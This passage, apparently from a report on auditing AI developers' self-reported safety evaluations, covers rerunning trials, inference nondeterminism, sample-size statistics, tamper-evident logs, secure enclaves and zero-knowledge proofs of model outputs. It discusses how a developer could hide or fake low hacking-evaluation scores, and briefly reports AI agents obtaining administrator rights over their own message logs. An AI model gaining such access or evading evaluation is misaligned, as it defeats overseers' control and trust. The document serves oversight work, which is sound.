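After checking the test set, the code and the model version, the auditor can rerun part of the evaluation. The same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the auditor has to compare the success rate in the rerun with the one the developer reported, and know how much the two could differ by chance even if the developer's figure is accurate.

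### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove deliberate randomness by making the model always pick the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

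The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> as 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks and all the text that follows.

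The effect is small on short questions. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Agents take many steps, so small differences have more time to grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier.

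In one harness, lowering the temperature of the model DeepSWE-preview from its recommended setting to zero cut its average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An auditor who lowers the temperature in the hope of a repeatable result may measure a weaker system than the developer did.

### Making model servers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab also wrote calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. Even after some improvement, the routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a job on a smaller model.

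Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added repeatable modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) credits the Thinking Machines work, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains that operators with suitable NVIDIA chips can turn its mode on with a single setting. Speed has been the main obstacle. *CoRun* (2026) found that a server's throughput fell by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may explain why people mostly use repeatable modes for debugging and verification. That may change, because the November 2026 system from Xin and colleagues took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes.

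However, repeatable modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested two configurations of vLLM's mode and two of SGLang's. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in every comparison, but the fourth matched in only 3 of 384 cases when the server processed the same text all at once instead of token by token. On Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test. The researchers' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons. Results can also depend on how many chips share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this problem with another set of routines.

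An auditor should ask whether the developer used such a mode and saved the random seeds, the numbers that determine the model's "random" choices. If so, the auditor may be able to replay a trial exactly, up to the point where a practice server responds differently. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on statistics.

### Designing the rerun

The auditor should draw tasks at random from all 120, without looking at the results. Rerunning only the 414 failures would be misleading, because if every task had a 31% chance of success, about 128 of them would succeed on the rerun by luck.

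With a limited budget, running many tasks once is usually better than running a few tasks many times. The developer's errors may affect only some tasks, and a wider sample is more likely to include one of those tasks.

Few developers will share the weights of an unreleased model, so the rerun will often take place on the developer's machines. The auditor should then run its own copy of the harness and use the developer's server only for the model's replies. If the auditor gets the weights, it has to match the computing resources of the original practice servers. A public online service is a poor substitute because its safeguards may make the model refuse the tasks.

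The rerun also has to use the same grader. In a small experiment, Singh (2026, *Certifying Compressed Language Models*) raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule for extracting final answers from the same outputs.

As with stored transcripts, the developer shouldn't know which results will be sampled until it has handed over all of them or their hashes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the same principle to train a model on untrusted contributors' computers. Verifiers could check a random sample of each contributor's output, and contributors couldn't predict which parts, so they had a reason to be honest about all of it. Secrecy is harder to keep during the rerun. A developer that recognises the auditor's requests could answer with a different model, so the auditor also needs evidence of what the server was running.

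Like the developer, the auditor should fix the number of trials and the statistical test in advance, and report every rerun.

### How many trials the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a true success rate of 31% from one of 40%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For two sets of independent trials, the number needed in each is

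*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.31 × 0.69 + 0.40 × 0.60] / (0.40 − 0.31)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

The developer has already run 600 trials, so the auditor only has to produce one of the two sets. Comparing against those 600 reduces the number of new trials needed to about 355, or three attempts at each task. If the auditor only wants to know whether the success rate is below 40%, it can compare its trials with that fixed rate, and about 225 are enough.

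Matching the results by task can save much more, because differences in difficulty cancel out if both sides attempt the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview is a useful guide because its average of 31.4% is so close to the invented score. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, its score would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The actual figure was 1.0, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance. (Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but the auditor can calculate the right figure for its own case from the developer's five attempts per task.)

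| Comparison | New trials needed |
|---|---|
| Two new sets of independent trials | 440 in each |
| New trials against the developer's 600 | 355 |
| New trials against the fixed 40% threshold | 225 |
| One trial per task, matched with the developer's results, if scores are as steady as DeepSWE-preview's | 60 |

The last row assumes that any change affects all tasks about equally. Running all 120 tasks once avoids that assumption and would detect a nine-point difference about 98% of the time. If the tasks were all equally hard, the same 120 trials would detect it only 46% of the time. An auditor who substitutes new tasks loses the benefit of matching. The auditor also can no longer treat the developer's 600 trials as independent, because five attempts at one task provide little information about a different task.

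The simplest matched test, McNemar's test, uses only the tasks on which the developer's and auditor's results differ. Suppose the developer's first pass had 37 successes out of 120 and the auditor's has 48. If these were two unrelated samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the auditor would have little evidence of a real difference. But suppose that 32 tasks were successes for both, five only for the developer, and 16 only for the auditor. If nothing had changed, each of the 21 disagreements would be equally likely to be a success for either side. A split at least as uneven as 16 to five would then occur only 2.7% of the time.

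Matching individual results can also reveal a change that doesn't affect the total. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their average scores were only 0.58 points apart, but 17.7% of the individual results differed. An auditor can check how often the developer's five passes disagree. If any two of them typically differ on 12 tasks and the auditor's pass differs from each of them on 30, something has probably changed, even if every pass has 37 successes.

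### Showing that two results agree

A rerun that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If an auditor runs 20 trials and eight succeed, the success rate is 40%, which is at the danger threshold but not significantly different from the developer's 31.0%. The auditor would be wrong to report that the rerun confirmed the developer's score.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test puts the burden of proof on showing that the results agree. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, such as five points, and concludes that the results agree only if the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. To check this, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and sees whether the whole interval lies within the margin. For the 31.0% figure, the margin has to be well under nine points, because other errors may also account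 for part of the gap to 40%.

Suppose the auditor runs each task twice and gets 79 successes out of 240, or 32.9%. If the scores are as steady as DeepSWE-preview's, the interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the auditor can conclude that the results agree within five points. If all the tasks are equally hard, the interval runs from −4.0 to 7.8 points, and the auditor can't conclude this because the interval extends past five points.

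Showing that two rates agree usually takes more data than showing that they differ greatly. If the true rates are both 31% and the margin is five points, two independent sets would need about 1,465 trials each for an 80% chance of passing. The developer's 600 trials would be too few no matter how many the auditor ran. If the auditor matches results by task and the scores are steady, 240 new trials are enough.

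Singh calculated similar requirements for companies that compress a model and advertise it as equivalent to the original. Certifying equivalence to within two points would typically take 1,855 questions with matching and 7,722 without. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because two identical models would pass only about 60% of the time with 1,855 questions. Raising that to the intended 80% takes about 39% more questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had stated a margin in advance.

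A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found significant differences for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within the chosen margin of ten. An auditor who runs thousands of trials could get a similar result, and should report both the difference and the margin.

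### Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA

The best evidence on whether developers' scores can be reproduced comes from Epoch AI. It took one model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with the score from its own runs.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
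| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. That seems right for large exaggerations, but the evidence on small ones is weaker. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, the test would reliably detect only gaps of at least roughly six to nine points. Only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 would pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin.

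Mistral's figure came from an outside evaluator whose result the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the developers' favor. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, so it is at most weak evidence of a real difference. Comparing the answers question by question would give a clearer result, because both sides used the same test.

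Epoch AI's comparison is reassuring about developers' honesty and competence on a public test that anyone can run. A developer that inflated its GPQA score would expect somebody to notice. Nobody outside the company can rerun an unpublished hacking evaluation, where a developer would gain from a score that was too low. Such evaluations also have more settings to get wrong. The comparison therefore gives an auditor little reason to skip rerunning a private safety test.

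### Two working rules

The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a community collection of evaluations, require contributors to run leading models on part of each new test and investigate if the score is more than 5% away from the original (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). To save money, contributors often use a random 10–20% of the questions or spend at most $100. Larger deviations are fairly common because researchers often don't publish their exact settings.

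This is a sensible way to find mistakes in new code, but it would make a poor audit test. Suppose all 120 tasks were equally hard, and the auditor checking the 31.0% score ran 24 of them once each and accepted any result within five points of that score. A model with a true success rate of 31% would pass the audit only about 34% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass 23% of the time, so the result would hardly help the auditor tell them apart. A fixed tolerance is useful only if the sample is large enough.

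*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of all the evaluations that developers submit. The sample would include every organisation at least once per cycle and otherwise favour results close to the framework's safety limits. The evaluator would flag any rerun whose result fell outside the developer's reported confidence interval.

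Directing the extra reruns to results near a limit is a good idea, since small errors matter most there. But rerunning 2% of evaluations is unlikely to catch a single bad one. If a developer submits 50 evaluations and one is rerun at random, a particular false result has a 98% chance of getting through.

Comparing the rerun with the developer's interval also doesn't account for random variation in the rerun. If two honest runs of the same size differ only by chance, the second result will fall outside the first run's 95% interval about 17% of the time. This comparison also favours developers that run fewer trials, because their intervals are wider. An interval for the difference between the two runs would solve both problems. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning a sample reduces the conflict of interest in self-evaluation but doesn't remove it.

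### Checking stored answers token by token

An auditor can also test whether the stored answers plausibly came from the stated model, without generating new ones. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the stored prompt and answer, and calculates what the model would have chosen at each point in the answer. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the existing text at once. Unlike regrading, this check doesn't assess whether the trial succeeded.

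Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the random seed for this. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the random number. Anyone with the seed can regenerate every *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the choice of token is almost fully determined. The method measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. The gap is zero if the recorded token matches the rerun's top token, and rounding differences should produce only small gaps.

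In experiments with three open-weight models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4-bit precision, but it needed thousands of tokens to detect subtler changes. For one model, it did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

These checks can also find unintentional errors. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The bug had kept the company's servers from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. A test for dangerous capabilities run on an affected server could have made the model look weaker than it was.

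The check requires the weights, the seeds and the developer's code for choosing tokens. An auditor without the seeds can still measure how likely the model was to produce the recorded text. Detecting some changes this way takes about five to ten times as much text, and a developer can defeat the method by adjusting the temperature.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead has the server save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as the model writes. Every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. A verifier recalculates the values and compares them with the record, allowing for small differences. For 600 trials of two million tokens each, the fingerprints would take up less than 10 gigabytes.

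In tests, the method detected every change of model, altered prompt and use of lower precision that the researchers tried, and it accepted honest runs on different chips. Ong and colleagues expect slight additional training or a minor change to the prompt to be much harder to detect. That is a serious limitation for an auditor trying to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

A fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone could write any text, run the correct model over it, and save a valid fingerprint. A developer could do that with an invented transcript of a failed hacking attempt. The seed-based check would expose the fake, because the model would have generated different tokens.

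But a developer that can choose its seeds could try several and keep one for which the model failed. The evaluation plan should therefore fix the seeds, preferably using a number the auditor supplies. Neither method would detect altered replies from the practice server, because the model's responses to them would still be genuine.

### Why a matching rerun doesn't rule out missing runs

Suppose the developer also tested the model with better tools, and it succeeded in 45% of trials, but the developer published only the 31.0% result. An auditor who reruns the published set-up will get about 31%, however many trials it uses, because the model performs that way with those tools. The token-level checks would also pass, since every transcript the developer supplied is authentic.

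A rerun gives some protection against a developer repeating the same set-up and publishing only the lowest score. But picking the lowest of five full runs would lower the average score by at most 2.2 points, which a rerun of 240 trials would usually not detect. The rerun also wouldn't show whether the developer had originally done one run or five.

If the scheduler log contains 60 jobs with no results, the auditor still has to find out what happened to them, even if its own rerun scores exactly 31.0%.

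## Relying on the developer's controls and on tamper-evident records

A large developer may run hundreds of evaluations on dozens of checkpoints, and no auditor has time to reconcile, regrade and rerun them all. AS 1105 also allows the auditor to test the controls over the data instead of the data itself. For the invented developer, the auditor would ask whether anyone could have lost, changed or hidden a trial without leaving a trace.

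### Controls over evaluation data

Financial auditors use the term "general IT controls" for the basic safeguards on a company's computer systems, such as rules about who can open a database or change a program. They translate fairly directly into questions about evaluations:

| Question | Sign of a weak control | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete or edit logs? | The evaluation team can alter its own finished logs | List every account with that permission; try to delete a dummy log |
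| Who approves changes to the harness? | Engineers can release their own changes | Match each change in the period to another person's approval |
| Does every run enter the register automatically? | Staff add runs by hand afterwards | Try to start a run without creating an entry |
| Can the people who report results alter them? | The author of the summary table can change verdicts | Try to change a verdict in a dummy run |
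| Who can copy a checkpoint? | Any researcher can download the weights | Read the download log; try to load the weights elsewhere |

The list of accounts has to include those of administrators, who can often delete things that ordinary engineers can't. It should also include accounts that AI agents use, since OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights on the system that held their own messages.

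### Attempting an unregistered run

Suppose the developer says that its launch program writes an entry in the run register before the first trial starts, and that nobody can load a checkpoint without using that program. Reading the program helps, but the auditor can learn more by trying to get around it.

The auditor first gets written consent from a senior manager and agrees on a harmless test, such as five tasks on an old checkpoint. The people who maintain the register shouldn't know the date. With the auditor watching, an engineer with ordinary permissions then tries to:

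1. start a run normally, stop it after two trials, and delete its entry from the register;
2. copy the harness to a personal folder, remove the line that writes to the register, and run it;
3. load the checkpoint in a different program and paste in the tasks by hand.

If the second attempt works, the register may be missing runs, and the auditor has to go back to comparing it with scheduler and billing records. If the attempt also sets off an alert and someone questions the engineer the next morning, the control detects unregistered runs but doesn't prevent them. The auditor should then read the earlier alerts and check how staff responded to each one.

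If the system blocks all three attempts, the auditor has good evidence about those routes on that day. An automatic control does the same thing every time until someone changes it, so one test can cover a longer period if the change history shows that the launch program and its permissions stayed the same. A control that depends on people can fail on any day, so the auditor has to sample it. If the auditor samples 25 harness changes and all have a proper approval, the auditor can conclude from the earlier formula, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 11% of all changes lacked one.

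### When to rely on controls

Testing controls saves the most work when there are many evaluations. Suppose the developer runs 40 evaluations on each of 25 checkpoints in a year. At three days each, testing all 1,000 directly would take 3,000 working days. If the evaluations share one launch program, one register and one storage system, the auditor might test those in a month and spend the remaining time on the few scores close to a threshold. The auditor can also test controls before a run, which helps if the developer releases models too often to wait for an audit after each one.

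Controls also provide evidence about completeness that result files can't. If nobody can run a checkpoint without creating a log entry, the auditor can use the log to check for runs it wasn't told about.

The approach works badly against managers who can override the controls. A research director could tell an administrator to switch off the register for a night, and every test of ordinary accounts would still find no problems. Financial auditors assume that managers at any company could override controls in this way, so they test some accounting entries directly, however good the controls look. An AI auditor should also directly test any score that determines whether the developer can release a model.

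An auditor can't rely on a control for runs that took place before it existed. If the 600 trials ran from 3 to 14 March and the automatic register started on 10 March, the register covers only the last five days. The developer may have imported the earlier runs, in which case someone compiled those entries by hand, even though they look the same as the automatic ones. The auditor should ask for the date of the first automatic entry.

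### Hashes, chained logs and commitments

Technical records can expose a change even when an administrator made it. A hash can expose a change to a single file if someone outside the company holds the hash. If the developer stores it beside the file, whoever edits the file can calculate a new one.

A chained log extends the idea to a list of runs. Each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the hash before it:

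*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, entry<sub>*i*</sub>)

If someone deletes run 413, the hash for run 414 no longer matches. That person could recalculate every later hash and produce a shorter chain with no visible break. To make this detectable, the developer regularly sends the latest hash to the auditor. A rewritten chain would not match the hashes the auditor already holds.

Someone can still remove entries made since the last deposit. With hourly deposits, a developer has at most an hour to see an unwelcome score and delete the run. Logging the start and end of each run as separate entries reduces the opportunity further. A hacking evaluation usually takes more than an hour, so the auditor would hold a hash covering the start entry before anyone knew the score. A start without an end would then show up as a gap, which partly makes up for the lack of the second entry that double-entry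 bookkeeping provides.

Similarly, the developer can deposit one hash for all 600 transcripts instead of 600 separate hashes. The developer hashes each transcript, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. To show that a transcript was among the 600, the developer reveals it and at most ten other hashes, and the auditor uses them to recalculate the root.

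A commitment uses a hash to fix something in advance without revealing it. Before the first trial, the developer hashes the checkpoint, harness, settings and test set together with a random string, and deposits the hash. Afterwards it reveals what it hashed, and the auditor checks that this matches the deposit. This protects the files as advance registration protects the plan. But a developer could deposit commitments for ten different set-ups and reveal only the one with the lowest score, so whoever receives the deposits should publish how many there were.

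These methods cost almost nothing, and a developer could adopt them within weeks. But they don't prevent anyone from hashing a false record, such as an invented transcript.

### Evaluation inside secure hardware

A developer can run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, to show that a real computation produced the record. An enclave is a protected part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside.

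*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation that runs inside an enclave. The enclave starts from a public software image and issues an attestation with an encryption key. The auditor checks the attestation and sends in the test code and questions, encrypted with that key, and the developer sends in the model the same way. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking hashes of the model, code and questions to one overall result, and publishes the statement in a public log. Later, a user can get an attestation that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested model.

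The auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, so this arrangement would suit a secret test of dangerous abilities. It also prevents several of the errors described in earlier sections, including edited verdicts and mixed-up checkpoints.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which used ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with the uncompressed model on a GPU:

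| Measure | Enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. If each of the 600 hacking trials used two million tokens, running them all on the prototype would cost about $70,000 and take about 21 years on one machine.

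The drop in accuracy is also a problem when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a compressed model may look safer than the original. The enclave can certify that the compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally capable.

Schnabl and colleagues expected the extra cost to fall to as little as five times with GPUs that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100. In 2025 they wrote that an enclave could not span several GPUs, which would rule out any model too large for one GPU. In a hacking evaluation, the practice servers must also run inside the enclave. Otherwise the attestation covers the model's commands but not the servers' replies.

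Everyone involved has to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves, for instance with malicious interrupts or by making two memory addresses refer to the same place. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but it would also make leaks more likely, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights or the questions.

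### Mathematical proofs of evaluation results

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and produces a file showing that a model with those weights gave a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software translates a model into arithmetic constraints. The developer runs the test as usual, then generates a proof for each answer. An auditor checks the proofs, confirms that they all contain the same hash of the weights, and recalculates the score from the outputs. If the outputs are sensitive, a further proof can combine them and reveal only the score, but then someone has to check the scoring code.

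Generating proofs took a lot of time and storage for all but tiny models. A simple image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof. A language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file called a proving key. Each further token needs its own proof. South and colleagues acknowledged that their system was too slow for frontier models.

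Later systems designed for language models are much faster. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which is meant to let users check which model answered them. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a rival system and compared it with FlashProve and zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024.

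| System | Model | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion (16.2 billion used for each token) | 223 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. It doesn't cover random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the proof is valid for the shorter reply. Sable proves every generated token, the point where the reply ended, and any random choices made from an agreed seed. An auditor of the 31.0% figure would need something closer to Sable, because verifying a single token would reveal little about a long hacking attempt.

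Unlike FlashProve, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. The 600 trials contain 1.2 billion tokens, which would take about 293,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens each.

At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, those 293,000 proofs would cost about $19,000, so money is no longer the main obstacle for a model of that size. Text length is a bigger one, because an agent's later steps depend on everything it has read so far. The longest text that Sable proved had 16,384 tokens, and tests with 32,000 ran out of memory. FlashProve's measurements used texts of 1,024 tokens.

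Both systems also require the developer to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. That is reassuring, but proving the whole-number model's score doesn't prove the original's.

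*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving the output of unmodified servers, including their random sampling. The main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song says that part of the argument that this version keeps secrets is unfinished.

An auditor can reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only some trials. South and colleagues suggest this for models in use, and it would also work for an evaluation. The developer commits to all 600 transcripts, the auditor picks some at random, and the developer proves that the model wrote them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking only a small part of each calculation. The server commits to all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree and reveals those along a randomly chosen path. Committing took 5.8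 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One check could miss a substitution, so the auditor would repeat it many times.

All these methods prove only the model's part of a trial. A hacking evaluation also depends on the practice server. Even the simpler job of proving that a model's code ran correctly is much harder than proving that the model wrote it, according to South and colleagues. For now, the auditor would have to check the server's replies and the grading by the ordinary methods.

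### Why a proof doesn't rule out other runs

Suppose the developer tests its model with five prompts on an ordinary cluster, then runs only the lowest-scoring prompt in an enclave. The attestation and the score are both genuine, but nothing in the attestation would show that the developer had tried four other prompts. Fresh random seeds from the auditor would remove only the part of the developer's advantage that came from luck.

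*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) describes a system of the same name that helps chatbots answer questions about earlier conversations, and Yadav published signed records of its benchmark results. The paper acknowledges that hashes and signatures can detect changes to those records, but don't stop a dishonest person from inventing a run, using known answers, or picking favourable outcomes outside the harness. The signed files also begin partway through the process, after a private program has selected the text for the model to read. For two comparison models, the paper relies on the owner's word about which model produced the answers, because signing the answers afterwards couldn't prove it.

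The public log in the design by Schnabl and colleagues doesn't fully solve the problem either. Their security analysis leaves out attacks that cut off communication, so a developer that controls the network might block a high score and start again. The enclave issues its first attestation before it receives the model, so if the public log included that attestation, an auditor could see that a session had started but no result was reported. The auditor still could not see which model the developer had loaded, because the hash of the model comes only at the end.

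A proof system can establish completeness only if the model can't run outside it. One way to ensure this would be to encrypt each checkpoint as soon as the training system saves it, and to release the key only to approved enclaves that record every start in an outside log. The auditor could then treat the log as a complete list of runs. The encryption and logging would have to cover every backup and every researcher who uses the model for another purpose. The weights would still be unprotected on the training cluster.

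Baker and colleagues consider a broader version, in which AI chips keep traces of what they do. They think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examined, but it has unsolved technical problems, and companies might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips could be added to existing data centres, though the strongest versions need new hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both methods until much more research is done.

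An auditor can already test how far a particular developer is from such a system by trying to load a checkpoint outside the launch program, as in the third attempt above. If the checkpoint loads, an attestation or a proof is still good evidence about the run it covers, but the auditor has to search for other runs.

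## Judging discrepancies and wording the findings

An auditor who checks 600 trials this closely will almost certainly find something wrong. Auditors call an item that fails a test an exception. Most exceptions are harmless, but an auditor can't tell whether one is harmless without knowing what caused it.

### Tracing an exception to its cause

Suppose the auditor reads the 22 randomly chosen failures and finds one that should have been a success. The model retrieved the secret string, but the grader rejected the answer because it ended with a space. A program can search all 414 failures for the same fault. If it finds nine cases, the corrected score is 195 out of 600, or 32.5%, and the auditor knows the full effect of that fault.

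If nobody can explain the wrong verdict, the auditor can't search the other failures for the same cause and has to assume that they contain similar errors. One error in 22 is 4.5%, which would mean about 19 misgraded trials among the 414. But the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 19.8% at 95% confidence, or about 82 trials. Only 54 are needed to reach the danger threshold, so the sample no longer offers reassurance if it contains even one unexplained error.

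Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor may treat such an exception as a one-off and leave it out of the calculation only in extremely rare circumstances. The auditor must have a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative.

The same cause may have affected other records. If five other evaluations use the grader that rejects trailing spaces, their scores are probably too low as well. After Anthropic learned that its first scan for internet access had missed some transcripts, it searched far more than the missed transcripts.

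### How one exception changes the sample size

A sample of 59 records without an exception supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the auditor finds one exception, it has to allow for two ways of getting so good a result by luck, namely no errors or exactly one:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

For *p* = 5%, the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93. The same calculation for the 13.0% tolerance on misgraded failures raises the sample from 22 to 35.

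| Exceptions found | Sample needed to support a rate below 5% | Sample needed to support a rate below 13.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 22 |
| 1 | 93 | 35 |
| 2 | 124 | 47 |

An auditor who finds one exception in 59 records can't simply test 34 more and claim the same confidence. The auditor has had two chances to pass the developer, first with no exceptions in 59 records and then with one in 93. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is about 7.5%, not 5%. A developer benefits from the same effect if it adds evaluation passes until its score falls below the threshold.

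The solution is to plan both stages in advance. For instance, the auditor could test 65 records, pass the developer if all are right, and extend the sample to 107 if exactly one is wrong. This keeps the risk just under 5%.

### Telling error from concealment

A corrected score doesn't show whether somebody meant to mislead. The PCAOB's sampling standard tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each misstatement as well as its size, and notes that fraud ordinarily has wider implications than a mistake. For example, an engineer who deleted an inconvenient run may have done the same elsewhere, while a typing error in one answer key suggests little about the others.

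Auditors can't observe intentions, but they can establish who made a change, when, and whether that person had already seen the score. They can also check whether the errors mostly raise or mostly lower the score. If staff mistyped ten verdicts at random, some of the mistakes should raise the score and some should lower it. Errors that all lower it are more suspicious, though a bug can also cause that pattern, as the trailing space did.

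The auditor should also find out what happened to the original records, because someone correcting a mistake usually has no reason to destroy them. The auditor should copy the relevant logs before asking about them, interview the people involved separately, and take the matter to a manager who had no part in the evaluation. If concealment still looks likely, the auditor should stop relying on other records that only those people controlled.

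### Three findings on the 31.0%

Suppose the grader was right about all 22 failures in the sample, but the auditor has three other findings.

The first is a rounding error. The developer's risk report gives the score as 31.1%, which no whole number of successes in 600 trials can give. Someone rounded the three category scores to 37%, 30% and 18% before combining them. The count of 186 successes is correct, and the error makes the model look very slightly more dangerous. The developer should correct the figure, and the auditor should check other tables made with the same spreadsheet, because rounding could matter for a model that scores 39.8%.

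The second discrepancy is the 60 missing trials. The developer has neither a transcript nor a valid explanation for 19 of them. In the worst case, if all 19 were successes, the total would be 205 successes out of 619 (33.1%), and 43 misgraded trials would be enough to reach the threshold, down from 54. The auditor can't accept the developer's statement that no other trials belong in the count, and should check the developer's other evaluations for jobs without results.

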